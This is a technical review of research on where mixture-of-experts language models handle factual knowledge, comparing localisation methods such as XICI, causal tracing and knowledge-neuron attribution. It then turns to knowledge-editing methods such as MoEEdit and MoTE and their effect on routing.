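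To test for this, the researchers could choose the experts using half of the languages and measure the success rate in the other half. If switching off experts chosen from English, Hindi and Turkish also removed the answer in Spanish and Korean, that would be strong evidence that the languages share parts of the model. If the effect appeared only in the first half, the shortlist would reflect how the model processes the question in those languages.

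The success rate also applies to the shortlist as a whole. Since switching off random experts does little harm, adding 15 irrelevant experts to a list of five important ones would hardly change the result. A shortlist could therefore have a high success rate even if most of its experts were false positives that the rank test and median threshold let through. Switching the experts back on one at a time would help find the important ones, although the answer might return only when several are on together.

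### Using English paraphrases instead of languages

XICI does not require the versions of a question to be in different languages, so Bandarkar and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro rephrase the 250 MultiLoKo questions in English and reviewed the results by hand. They could get at most about ten paraphrases per question while keeping the quality high and the meaning the same. Including the original, each question had 11 versions, compared with 31 in the multilingual experiment.

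| Model and versions | Questions right in every version | Questions wrong in every version | Average experts per shortlist | Success rate | Gain rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 11 phrasings | 70 | 104 | 9.7 | 34.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM, 31 languages | 0 | 92 | 15.2 | 50.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen, 11 phrasings | 37 | 88 | 9.4 | 18.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen, 31 languages | 0 | 111 | 9.1 | 34.5% | 3.0% |

The paraphrases worked less well in both models. Bandarkar and colleagues explain that the English phrasings are too alike, so the model tends to get all of them right or all wrong and uses similar experts for each. The smaller number of versions also weakens the statistical test.

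The number of versions could account for part of the gap between languages and paraphrases, so we can't conclude from this that languages are inherently better. The two sets of shortlists also cover different questions. In GLM, the paraphrase shortlists are a third shorter, but length can't explain the gap in Qwen, where the shortlists are almost equally long.

The two experiments also test different answers. The paraphrase experiment presumably measures whether the model loses answers in English, its strongest language, while the multilingual experiment includes many languages in which its knowledge may be more fragile. And the researchers tested the cap of 25 experts on the multilingual version. For a fairer comparison, they could draw 11 of the 31 languages at random, use only questions for which both methods find experts, and test both shortlists on the same answers.

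All the paraphrases are in English, so differences in fluency, script or language family can't explain why the model uses some experts more when it answers correctly. Switching off around ten experts removed 34.5% of the correct answers in GLM and 18.2% in Qwen, while switching off random experts in the multilingual MultiLoKo experiment removed 4.1% and 2.9%. So XICI can find experts that matter for an answer without relying on differences between languages. The wording of the answer remains a possible confounder here too.

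The researchers could also use the paraphrases to test whether languages share these experts. They could select experts using only the English phrasings, switch those experts off, and ask the question in Korean or Swahili. If the model could no longer give the answer in those languages either, the selection could not have depended on anything peculiar to them.

### Other routes to the same answer

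More than half of GLM's correct answers stayed correct after the ablation, as did nearly two thirds of Qwen's. In these cases, XICI may have missed the important experts, or the model may have found the answer without them. Bandarkar and colleagues think the second explanation is often right, which would mean the success rate understates the importance of the experts XICI found.

Bandarkar and colleagues base this argument on the spurious gains. After ablation, the models corrected 3.9% and 3.4% of their wrong answers, more than the researchers expect from variation between runs, and the gains were most common in English. They infer that blocking the usual route sometimes sends the question along another one that leads to the right answer. Presumably this can also happen when the model was originally right. The answer then stays the same, and the researchers record a failed ablation even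 though the model had relied on the experts they removed.

The argument is plausible, but the spurious gains are weak evidence for it. The models gained almost as many answers when the researchers switched off random experts (3.9% in GLM and 3.2% in Qwen). By the same calculation as before, both models were about one percentage point more accurate with random experts switched off than with all experts available. The gains therefore don't depend on blocking the experts that the model normally uses for the fact. Some wrong answers may be borderline, as in Piratla and colleagues' account of chance variation, so that almost any small disturbance can make them correct.

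*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence for redundancy. It examines models made by merging the weights of others, in which the routers often choose different experts than in the original model. It compares the layer outputs from the old and new choices using the cosine, which is 1 if two outputs point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The experts that entered and left had little in common, with average cosines below 0.1 even for the most similar pairs, but the layers' combined outputs had average cosines between 0.90 and 0.98.

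Much of this similarity comes from experts that both choices share. If eight experts had equal weights and unrelated outputs of the same size, replacing one of them would still leave a cosine similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. The study therefore also tested random choices with the same overlap and weights, and their similarity was 0.11 to 0.15 lower. This suggests that different groups of experts can produce similar outputs even when no single expert is a close substitute for another. However, similar outputs in one layer do not guarantee the same final answer.

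Athmaram and colleagues found signs of similar resilience in Qwen3-30B-A3B. On prompts about religion or clock times, they removed one expert that the router had selected and compared the result with removing another active expert. The two removals did not reliably differ in how well the model predicted the relevant words. They suggest that the model may compensate for the loss of one expert, but the clock-time test was unlikely to detect an effect because the model already assigned 99.98% probability to the right kind of token before any expert was removed.

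Redundancy would also explain why ablation is much less effective when the model originally answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. XICI therefore works best on facts that the model gets right in only some languages, and its results may reveal little about how the model recalls well-known facts such as the capital of France.

But we shouldn't adjust the success rate upwards just to account for redundancy. Answers would also survive if the shortlists contained many irrelevant experts, and the rate may be too high because of unmatched controls, testing in the same languages, and harm from replacement experts. We can't tell from the current experiments which of these errors is larger.

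### Necessity, sufficiency and storage

The results indicate that, for many combinations of question and language, either the model needs at least one shortlisted expert to answer correctly or the expert that replaces it causes the error. The shortlist is rarely necessary for recalling a fact at all, because after ablation GLM could still answer 82% of the questions in at least one language, and Qwen could answer 88%.

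An expert would be sufficient if activating it were enough to make the model recall the fact in a language where it had failed. Raising the router logits of the shortlisted experts did not help, which Bandarkar and colleagues attribute to information missing from earlier layers. They therefore call the experts "necessary, but not sufficient".

Experiments by Athmaram and colleagues suggest that how strongly the experts are promoted may matter too. They found the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B uses most often for Chinese words about religion and promoted them in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". This made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as promoting random experts did. Yet their total probability was still under 1%, and the model's text hardly changed.

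The effect depended on the routing weight. With a weight of 0.42, about what the top expert in a layer normally gets, the religion experts made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. With a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, they had no effect. Athmaram and colleagues set these weights before rescaling, so the actual weights were somewhat higher. Getting an expert into the top eight may therefore have little effect if its weight stays low. Even a large increase in the likelihood of a subject's words is also much less specific than making a model name a particular species.

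*Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) argues that routers give low scores to the experts that hold rare knowledge, and proposes activating those experts during use, without further training, so that the model makes up fewer facts. If this works for individual facts, promoting experts may have failed in the XICI paper more because the method was simple than because of the experts themselves. Bandarkar and colleagues describe their attempt as brief, so a better method might still succeed.

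Neither kind of experiment shows where the fact is stored, because switching off an expert that recognises the question can produce the same wrong answer as switching off one that supplies the name. An expert might also be needed only to write *habilis* after the model has written *Homo*.

Asking related questions with the same experts switched off could separate some of these roles. The researchers could ask which early human species has a name that means "handy man". The answer is also *Homo habilis*, but the question isn't about stone tools. If the model gets this question wrong too, the experts probably help it produce the name. The researchers could also ask whether *Homo habilis* was the first species associated with stone tools, which needs only a yes or no. If the model reliably answers yes to this and no to the same question about other species, the fact is still available in the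 model, and the missing experts were needed only to retrieve or express it.

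## Other ways to find where a fact is handled

XICI can examine a fact only if the model fails to recall it in some languages. Other methods don't need such failures. Some look for the parts that a model uses for the same fact in every language. Others disrupt the model's processing of a question, then restore one part at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. Much of this work began with dense models, where the usual unit of study is the neuron, a single value inside a feed-forward block.

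### Neurons that matter in two languages

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that help a model recall the same fact in English and Chinese. They used statements such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___" to test two dense models: m-BERT, which fills in blanks, and m-GPT, which continues text.

They scored each neuron with a technique called integrated gradients. Let F(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value w. If the neuron's actual value is w₁ and its baseline value is w₀, its score is

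$$\text{Attr} = (w_1 - w_0) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}\big(w_0 + \alpha(w_1 - w_0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The derivative measures how fast the probability changes with the neuron's value, and the integral adds up those changes as the neuron moves from its baseline to its actual value. The baseline is the value the neuron takes when a neutral symbol replaces one word of the question. Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation for each word, added the results, and divided the sum by the layer's total.

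If only this neuron changes, the score before that division is simply F(w₁) − F(w₀). If the answer has a probability of 40% with the neuron at its actual value and 25% with it at its baseline, the score is 0.15. An ablation that reset the neuron to its baseline would measure the same difference. Gradients take less computation because one series of calculations can score a whole layer of neurons if they all change together. The scores divide the joint change among the neurons.

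Scores tend to be larger in some languages than in others, so each language k gets its own threshold. The method keeps the neurons that pass in every language:

$$T_k = \tau_k \max_i \text{Attr}_k(i), \qquad N_k = \{\, i : \text{Attr}_k(i) > T_k \,\}, \qquad L = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} N_k$$

Suppose the highest score is 0.08 in English and 0.02 in Chinese, and τ is 0.3 for both. The thresholds are then 0.024 and 0.006. A neuron that scores 0.030 in English and 0.010 in Chinese passes both, but a single threshold of 0.024 would exclude it in Chinese.

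Chen and colleagues checked the neurons found in each language by suppressing or boosting them. For each intervention, they divided the average change in the fact's probability by the change for an unrelated fact, then added the two ratios. In Chinese, the total rose from 5.6 with an earlier gradient method to 10.3 with theirs for m-BERT, and from 5.4 to 7.9 for m-GPT. In English, the gains were only 2% for m-BERT and 8% for m-GPT.

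The check is less strict than it looks, because the unrelated fact always came from a different type of question. A neuron that helps with every question about capital cities would still count as specific to Tanzania's capital if it had no effect on questions about musicians, for example. Bandarkar and colleagues had a better chance of noticing this problem because they switched off the experts for one prehistory question while asking another.

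Xu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *Language Representation Projection*, give a rough measure of how much an intersection can include components that aren't specific to a fact. They identified neurons in mBERT for whole relations, such as "capital of", in English and Chinese. The English and Chinese sets overlapped by 17.9% when the relation was the same and by 11.5% when it was different. So we would expect nearly two thirds of the overlap for the same relation even between different relations.

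### Neurons that back each other up

Chen and colleagues also found what they call degenerate neurons, which can stand in for one another. Let P be the probability of the correct answer with all the fact's neurons working. Two neurons a and b form a degenerate pair if

$$P - P_{\text{without } a} \le T_{\text{low}}, \qquad P - P_{\text{without } b} \le T_{\text{low}}, \qquad P - P_{\text{without } a, b} > T_{\text{high}}$$

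Suppressing either neuron alone does little, but suppressing both lowers the probability substantially. A backup group could have more than two neurons, but the number of possible groups doubles with every extra neuron, so the researchers tested only pairs. Ten neurons can form 45 pairs, compared with 1,023 groups of any size.

T_high should be at least twice T_low. Otherwise, two neurons that contribute independently could qualify as a pair even though neither backs up the other. For example, if T_low were 5 percentage points and T_high were 8, two neurons that each contributed 4.5 points would qualify.

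Chen and colleagues also found degenerate pairs in BERT and GPT-2, which are monolingual, so the pairs can't all be separate copies of a fact for different languages. The pairs are direct evidence of the kind of redundancy that Bandarkar and colleagues suspect in their experts, though the evidence comes from much smaller models without experts.

The same search could improve XICI's ablations. Testing experts one at a time will miss a backup pair, and switching off a whole shortlist will disable the pair only if both experts are on it. Trying every pair among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B would take nearly 19 million runs per question, but a shortlist of 25 has only 300 pairs.

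### Allowing for disagreement between wordings and languages

An intersection can only shrink as we add languages, and a single badly worded question can remove a useful neuron. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, therefore replaced it with a score that favours neurons with high and consistent values. Their method, MATRICE, uses about three wordings of each of 7,849 facts in each of seven languages. It first computes gradient scores much as Chen and colleagues did, then combines them over the wordings in one language:

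$$s_k = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{mean} - \alpha_2 \cdot \text{standard deviation}$$

After rescaling these scores to run from 0 to 1, it combines them over languages in the same way:

$$S = \beta_1 \cdot \text{mean}_k(\bar{s}_k) - \beta_2 \cdot \text{standard deviation}_k(\bar{s}_k)$$

where s̄ is the rescaled score and the αs and βs are weights that the researchers choose. The method keeps neurons whose S exceeds a set fraction of the highest S for that fact.

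Suppose a neuron's rescaled scores in four languages are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.25, and the cut-off is 0.3. An intersection would reject the neuron because 0.25 is below the cut-off. With both βs set to 1, MATRICE gives it a score of 0.74 − 0.28 = 0.46 and keeps it.

The rescaling formula in the paper seems to contain a slip. As printed, it compares a neuron's score in one language only with the same neuron's scores in other languages, so every neuron's scores would range from 0 to 1, even if the neuron was nearly irrelevant. The paper's summary of the procedure describes rescaling "for each language", which suggests that the researchers compared different neurons within a language, as the example assumes.

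Cao and colleagues tested MATRICE on mBERT, mGPT, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B by setting the chosen neurons to zero or doubling their values. As expected, zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling raised it, and both changes were larger than with neurons chosen by a plain intersection. In rare cases, though, random neurons had a larger effect than those chosen by either method.

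Variation in wording mattered more than variation between languages. When the researchers used a single wording per language, the effect dropped to 82.5–86.5% of its full size, depending on the model. When they kept the wordings but went back to intersecting languages, it dropped to 90.5–93.5%. XICI uses only one wording of each question per language, so averaging routing weights over several wordings in each language might improve its shortlists too.

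However, MATRICE's neurons were not very specific. Erasing those chosen for one fact also changed about 90% of answers to unrelated questions. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the large number of neurons they had to alter.

Chen and colleagues also found the most shared neurons in the model's last one or two layers, and Cao and colleagues found them in the last few. Later research on dense models, which Bandarkar and colleagues review, places representations shared between languages mostly in the middle layers. The measures used may explain the difference. Neurons near the end have a short path to the output, so they can change the answer's probability directly. A neuron that only makes the model more confident in whatever answer it has reached would score well in every language. Recent studies now trace where recall fails rather than list shared neurons, as in the work on the late conversion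 of English answers into other languages.

### What each comparison lets through

Intersection and XICI tend to make opposite mistakes. The table shows how each method would, in principle, treat four kinds of neuron or expert.

| What the part does | Intersection over languages | XICI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a fact the model knows in every language | Keeps it | Can't test it |
| Recalls a fact the model knows in only some languages | Drops it if the comparison includes the others | Keeps it |
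| Handles short factual questions in general | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Helps the model read well-resourced languages | Drops it | May keep it |

An intersection of experts could therefore cover the facts that XICI can't, if another step removed the generalist experts. XICI already removes them by subtracting each expert's usual weight in each language. We could do the same for a fact that a model knows in every language, then look for experts that remain unusually active in all of them.

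*Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* used a similar correction in mBERT. It compared each neuron's activity on a fact with its activity on other facts that share the same relation, so a neuron that responds to every question about workplaces would not stand out for any one of them. It then took each fact's 50 most distinctive neurons in each language and measured the overlap between two languages as the number of neurons in both lists divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.24, which corresponds to about 19 shared neurons out of 50.

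Facts vary widely around that average. For the statement that William Pitt the Younger worked in London, English and German had similar patterns, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed. Keeping only the neurons active in all four languages would discard those that only one pair shares. XICI could miss them too, because each set would be active in only half of the languages with correct answers.

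The study also tried to separate facts that mBERT transferred between languages from facts it learned in each. It searched mBERT's Wikipedia training text for passages that mention both the subject and the answer. If mBERT answered correctly in a language with no such passage, it may have transferred the fact from another language. But many of these facts were easy to guess, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D, or that a person with a Korean name speaks Korean. Only a minority, such as the network that first aired *Crime & Punishment*, gave better evidence of transfer. For any method that compares languages, correct answers in several languages may therefore come from the same guess rather than from shared knowledge.

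### Repairing one expert at a time

The closest alternative to XICI, expert-aware causal tracing, works in a single language and tests experts directly. In causal tracing, researchers damage a model's input and then copy parts of an undamaged run into the damaged one. If copying a part restores the answer, that part carried useful information. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) extended this method from whole layers to single experts in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*.

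They used English statements from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true next word is "Virginia" and the false one is "Milan". They measured the model's preference as the difference between its raw scores for the two words:

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{false})$$

They then added random noise to the representation of the subject, here the name of the road, which lowers Δ. Finally, they restored one part of the model at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The rescue is how much this raises Δ.

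To restore a single expert e, they replaced its damaged contribution with its undamaged one. Using the notation for routing weights and expert outputs, this means adding

$$\delta_e = g_e^{\text{clean}}\, E_e(x^{\text{clean}}) - g_e^{\text{noised}}\, E_e(x^{\text{noised}})$$

to the layer's output. The other experts keep their weights, and no substitute enters. This differs from XICI's ablation, which makes the router pick a replacement.

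Lu and colleagues used 128 facts per model to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on another 128. An expert qualified only if the model used it on at least 64 of the first 128 facts, so one or two lucky cases could not decide the result. As controls, they restored other experts that the router picked for the same fact in the same layer. An expert's specificity is its rescue minus the average rescue of those controls.

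| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts picked per token | 8 | 2 |
| Chosen layer | 44 | 19 |
| Rescue from the whole expert layer | +0.901 | +0.457 |
| Chosen expert | 69 | 6 |
| Rescue from that expert | +0.463 | +0.099 |
| Specificity | +0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the average rescue from layer 44. The control experts were all ones the router had picked for the same token, so they are a stronger control than random experts. Lu and colleagues also compared expert 69 with the active expert whose routing weight was closest to its own, and scaled the two contributions to equal size. Expert 69's advantage shrank from 0.459 to 0.188, so heavy use explains only part of the effect. XICI's ablations have no such control.

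The expert's contribution also depended on the fact. When the researchers inserted its contribution from a different fact, the average rescue was −0.032. The choice of expert was stable, with expert 69 ranking first in all 25 combinations of data split and minimum number of uses that they tried, and again when they left out whole relations during selection.

The noise lowered the model's preference for the true answer by about 5.7 on average. Layer 44 repaired only about 16% of this damage, and expert 69 repaired about 8%, half of the layer's effect. The expert's share stayed near 8% when Lu and colleagues used weaker or stronger noise. Restoring the expert raised the probability of the true answer in 67% of cases but never made that answer the most probable one. It had the largest effect of any active expert in its layer for 53 of 115 facts.

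In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the other expert that the router had picked. Together, the two experts restored about as much as the whole layer, which is almost guaranteed because the layer's output is the sum of their contributions. Lu and colleagues therefore compared the pair with other pairs. It beat the average of eight randomly chosen pairs by 0.303, but this is an easy comparison because most random pairs include inactive experts, which had nothing to restore. In the 70 cases where at least three experts were active in one run or the other, the original pair beat the average alternative pair drawn from those experts by 0.176, which is better evidence that the particular combination matters.

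Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's experts may have narrower roles than Mixtral's because they are smaller and more numerous. They also point out that the models differ in their training data, tokens and test facts, so comparing only these two models can't show why the results differ.

### An expert that XICI would not find

XICI could not have shortlisted expert 69 for Qwen, because the expert is in layer 44 and XICI excludes the last six layers. Even without that rule, the expert looks like the kind XICI is designed to remove, because the model used it on 116 of the 128 test facts. With perfectly even routing, the model would have used it on only about eight.

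Its effect also varied with the kind of fact. The average rescue was above 0.8 for relations about citizenship, countries, headquarters and places of work, but almost zero for genres and for the positions that athletes play. Each relation had only five to nine facts, so these averages are uncertain. Still, they are more consistent with the expert helping the model name places than with it holding any single fact.

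Such an expert can nevertheless make a different contribution to each fact. An expert's output depends on the hidden state it receives, so expert 69 could push the model towards "Virginia" for one question and "France" for another with the same routing weight. Lu and colleagues compare these outputs, whereas XICI records only the weights. Once the usual weight is subtracted, expert 69 would not stand out in XICI on either question. Lu and colleagues also require at least 64 uses, which excludes any expert that serves only one fact. Because the two methods select different kinds of expert, their results can both be right.

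Differences in token position probably matter most for the choice of layer. Lu and colleagues restored experts only at the last token of the prompt. By then, earlier layers may already have retrieved the answer, and layer 44 may only strengthen it. Their test with contributions from other facts can't rule this out, because an expert that amplifies the right answer would also produce a different output for each fact. XICI averages over all tokens, including the subject's, where a model may do much of its retrieval.

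The averaging can also hide an expert like this one if the model uses it mainly on the last token. Its average could then be too low for XICI to count it even as a generalist, so XICI would miss it even though no filter removed it.

The questions also differ. CounterFact's statements are in English and have single-token answers, and Lu and colleagues kept only facts on which the model clearly preferred the true answer. XICI's questions are obscure enough that the model fails in many languages. XICI avoids layers near the end of the model because an expert there that promotes English place names might do little for an answer in Bengali or Japanese.

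Lu and colleagues used the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, while Bandarkar and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Further training may have changed what expert 69 does or how often the router picks it. Researchers could check this by repeating the causal tracing on the instruction-tuned version, then switching off expert 69 while asking XICI's questions in every language. If the model stopped answering many questions about places correctly in English but few in other languages, the expert would probably help to express answers. If it stopped answering them correctly in all languages, that would suggest that XICI's layer filter removes something important.

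Researchers could also combine the two approaches. XICI produces pairs of runs in which the model answers the same question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Researchers could copy the contributions of shortlisted experts from the successful run into the failed one. This would use a natural failure instead of one caused by added noise. It would also go further than raising the experts' router logits, because it would supply their outputs from the successful run. Researchers would need to match token positions between languages, which is easiest at the last token of the prompt.

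### Gradients and deactivation for experts

Gradient methods are harder to apply to experts than to neurons in a dense model. Integrated gradients assume that the output changes smoothly as a value moves from its baseline to its actual level. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small change can make a router swap one expert for another, which makes the output jump. Suppose the probability of the answer rises smoothly from 10% to 20%, jumps to 35% when a router swaps experts, and rises smoothly to 40%. The total change is 30 points, but the gradients add up to only 15. The missing 15 points come from the change of expert, which is what we want to measure.

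Switching experts off, as Li, Wang and colleagues did in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, avoids this problem. According to Bandarkar and colleagues, that method uses deactivation to locate the experts, whereas XICI uses it only to check experts it has already chosen. They conclude that the two methods' numerical results can't be compared directly.

If we choose the experts whose removal does the most damage and then report that damage as a success rate, the rate will be too high, because some of the damage is due to chance. A fair test would choose experts on one set of wordings and measure the damage on another. XICI has a milder version of this problem, since it chooses and tests experts in the same languages.

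Deactivating experts also takes a lot of computation. Testing each of Qwen's 6,144 experts separately on XICI's 783 questions, in English alone, would take 4.8 million runs, more than 250 times as many as XICI uses to record the routing in every language. XICI could narrow the search first, and a slower method could then test the experts that remain.

Even a perfect attribution method might not find a small group of responsible experts. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues, argues that sparse routing spreads knowledge more widely than in dense models, making it harder to locate. The modest 8% repair from expert 69 fits this view. Bandarkar and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that experts specialise early in training. This is compatible with widely spread knowledge, because a fact may depend on many experts that each have a narrow role.

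### Testing a method on a planted fact

None of these comparisons can show which method is right, because nobody knows in advance where a model handles a natural fact. One solution is to plant a fact in a known place. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this for dense models in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). They trained new information into a small, chosen set of weights, then checked whether localisation methods could find those weights.

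Neither Bandarkar and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues ran such a test on experts. Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that ablation is only a proxy for correct localisation. Lu and colleagues note that their scores can't be compared directly with those from studies of routing or attribution, and leave a common benchmark to future work.

A basic version for XICI would be fairly simple to build. Researchers could invent a fact, pick one expert in a middle layer that the model already uses for the English question, and train only that expert's weights until the model gives the invented answer. Because nothing else changes, the router in that layer would send the question to the same experts as before. The model should then tend to give the invented answer in languages whose questions reach the trained expert and fail in the others. XICI should shortlist that expert, whereas a random list of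 20 from the 4,608 experts it examines in Qwen would include it only about once in 230 attempts.

This would be an easy test, because it builds XICI's main assumption into the model. A harder version would divide the fact among experts in several layers, or let training change the attention blocks too. Scoring would also need care, because experts that don't store the fact might still help to retrieve it. If researchers planted a fact in five experts and XICI returned 20, including three of the five, it would have found 60% of the storage locations. Some of the other 17 might help identify the subject or pass information about the question to the trained experts, so they shouldn't all be counted as errors. Switching off each of the 17 separately, and in pairs in case one backs up another, would help to distinguish those experts from false positives.

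## Using the location of a fact to edit it

Bandarkar and colleagues switched experts off but changed no weights, so their paper offers no direct evidence that XICI's shortlists would help edit a fact. Any argument that they would is indirect and depends on how editing works in mixture-of-experts models, whether knowing a fact's location has helped people edit dense models, and whether an edit made in one language carries over to others.

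### Changing one entry in a key-value store

Locate-then-edit methods find the weights thought to hold a fact and then change them. In a dense model, they usually edit the last matrix of a feed-forward block. As in the key-value view of a single expert, this matrix W maps a key k (for example, one representing "the capital of France") to a value v (representing "Paris").

Gu and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Researchers first pick a layer, typically by causal tracing. With all weights frozen, they then adjust that layer's output until the model gives the new answer, say "Lyon", and record the adjusted output as the target value. Finally they look for a small change Δ to W that makes the old key produce the new value:

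$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, and V₁ holds their target values. K₀ holds keys whose values should stay the same, and λ sets the penalty on large changes. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so we can solve it in one step without training.

Suppose the key for France's capital is (1, 1), and let r be the change we want in its value. If we protect no other keys, every other key's value changes in proportion to its overlap with (1, 1). A key of (1, −1) has no overlap and keeps its value, but the value of a key of (1, 0), perhaps for Belgium's capital, changes by half of r. If we add (1, 0) to K₀ and make λ tiny, the solution puts the whole change into the second coordinate. The value for France still changes by r, and the value for Belgium stays the same. But the value of (1, −1), which we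 didn't protect, now changes by −r, so editors need a large and varied K₀.

### What experts change

In a mixture-of-experts layer, each expert has its own last matrix and computes its own key. Solving for all the experts' last matrices together requires inverting a matrix whose side is the number of experts times the length of a key. With 128 experts, this inversion takes about two million times as much computation as the inversion for one expert.

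The experts also share one output, so an editor must decide how to divide the change among them. For a single fact with no protected keys, the least-squares solution gives expert n this share of the change in the layer's output:

$$\frac{g_n^2\,\|k_n\|^2}{\sum_m g_m^2\,\|k_m\|^2}$$

Here g is the routing weight. If two experts have weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and keys of equal length, the first supplies 88% of the change and the second 12%. Most of the change therefore comes from the experts that the router already weights heavily for that prompt.

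The third difficulty is routing shift, in which an edit to one layer changes which experts later layers use. The router logit for each expert measures how well the hidden state lines up with that expert's vector. An edit in layer 5 alters the hidden state that enters layer 6, which can change the logits in layer 6 and activate different experts. Their outputs then alter the input to layer 7, and so on.

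### MoEEdit

Gu and colleagues designed MoEEdit to limit routing shift at a manageable cost. For each expert, they collect keys from 100,000 samples and find the directions that those keys barely use. A projection matrix P keeps only these directions, and the editor solves

$$\min_{\{\hat\Delta_n\}} \sum_{i} \Big\| \sum_{n} g_{i,n}\big(W_n k_{i,n} + \hat\Delta_n P_n k_{i,n}\big) - v_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{n} \|\hat\Delta_n\|^2$$

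where i runs over the facts to edit. The objective no longer needs a K₀ term, because P removes any change that would affect the sampled keys. If the expert's output on a protected prompt stays the same, later routers receive the same input and pick the same experts.

In the France example, P would discard the first coordinate and keep the second. This would leave 1 from the key (1, 1), but only 0.1 from a key of (1, 0.1), so the weights would have to change ten times as much to produce the same value. Facts whose keys resemble those of ordinary text are therefore harder to edit. The protection is also approximate, because P keeps directions in which the sample keys have small components, and it can't cover the edited prompts, whose outputs have to change.

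To avoid inverting a huge matrix, MoEEdit solves for one expert at a time while holding the others fixed. It computes the part of the target that the other experts don't produce, fits the current expert to that remainder, and moves to the next expert. The problem has a single minimum, so repeated passes approach the joint solution. The researchers used four passes for Qwen3-30B-A3B and ten for GPT-OSS-20B, a model that picks four of 32 experts per token.

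MoEEdit edits layers 3 to 7 of Qwen and layer 5 of GPT-OSS. The paper lists these layers among its settings and reports no causal tracing for either model. Within each layer, MoEEdit updates the experts that are active for the current batch of 50 facts, rather than a few experts chosen for each fact. A batch may activate many of the layer's experts. If routing were even, 50 tokens that each use eight of 128 experts would reach about 123 of them. Real routing is less even, so the number will be lower.

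### A faster editor that changes every expert

*Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster editor, MoTE, which takes 77 seconds to make 1,000 edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 477 for MoEEdit, not counting the time to find the target values. Most of the saving comes from solving the problem only in the last edited layer and reusing the solution at reduced strength in earlier ones. Layer 7, the last one edited, gets the full solution, layer 6 gets half, layer 5 a third, and so on.

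MoTE also limits the update to a small set of patterns that a layer's experts share. It finds them with a Tucker decomposition, which approximates a three-dimensional block of weights (experts by outputs by inputs) using a small core and a few directions along each side. Each expert's update is its own mixture of the same few changes. This generally alters every expert in an edited layer, including those the router did not select for the fact.

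Both teams made 1,000 edits in batches of 50 and tested them on CounterFact and zsRE, a set of questions such as which university Watts Humphrey attended. Efficacy is success on the edited prompt, generalisation is success on paraphrases of it, and specificity measures whether the model still handles other prompts correctly. All scores below are percentages for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: generalisation | CounterFact: specificity | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: generalisation | zsRE: specificity |
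|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 | 41.3 | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 | 64.0 | 41.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| MoEEdit, run by Gu and colleagues | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 78.0 | 42.8 |
| MoEEdit, run by Maksimov and colleagues | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 75.3 | 67.3 | 43.2 |
| MoTE | 97.0 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 72.6 | 63.9 | 42.7 |

The 99.3% needs careful interpretation. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would output something else. On zsRE, the new answer has to be the model's top choice, which probably explains part of the lower score. MoEEdit's results also differ by up to 11 points between the two papers, which is more than the gap between MoEEdit and MoTE in the second paper. The teams may have used different releases of Qwen, since only Maksimov and colleagues specify the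 July 2025 release.

On GPT-OSS-20B, MoEEdit reached 95.9% efficacy on CounterFact but only 44.1% generalisation, below the 58.4% from plain fine-tuning. Editing three layers instead of one doesn't seem to help, since Maksimov and colleagues tried it and got 38.8%. An edit that often fails on a reworded English prompt is unlikely to do better on a Korean one.

MoTE's shared patterns might help edits generalise to paraphrases. Removing them while keeping the same fast procedure lowered generalisation on Qwen3-30B-A3B from 82.6% to 69.7%. A paraphrase can send the question to different experts, and an edit that reaches all of them could still work. This explanation is speculative, and on GPT-OSS the shared patterns slightly lowered generalisation. If the explanation is right, spreading an edit across many experts could work better than confining it to a few well-chosen ones.

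### Routing after a thousand edits

Gu and colleagues measured routing shift by comparing the experts picked before and after editing. Their similarity score is the number of experts in both selections divided by the number in either. If seven of eight experts stay the same, the similarity is 7/9, or 78%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the edited prompts, in layers 11 to 40. The last column converts the average similarity into a rough number of experts replaced.

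| Editor | Routing similarity | Experts replaced, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24–30% | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change | 47–54% | 2.6 |
| MoTE | 60–74% | 1.5 |
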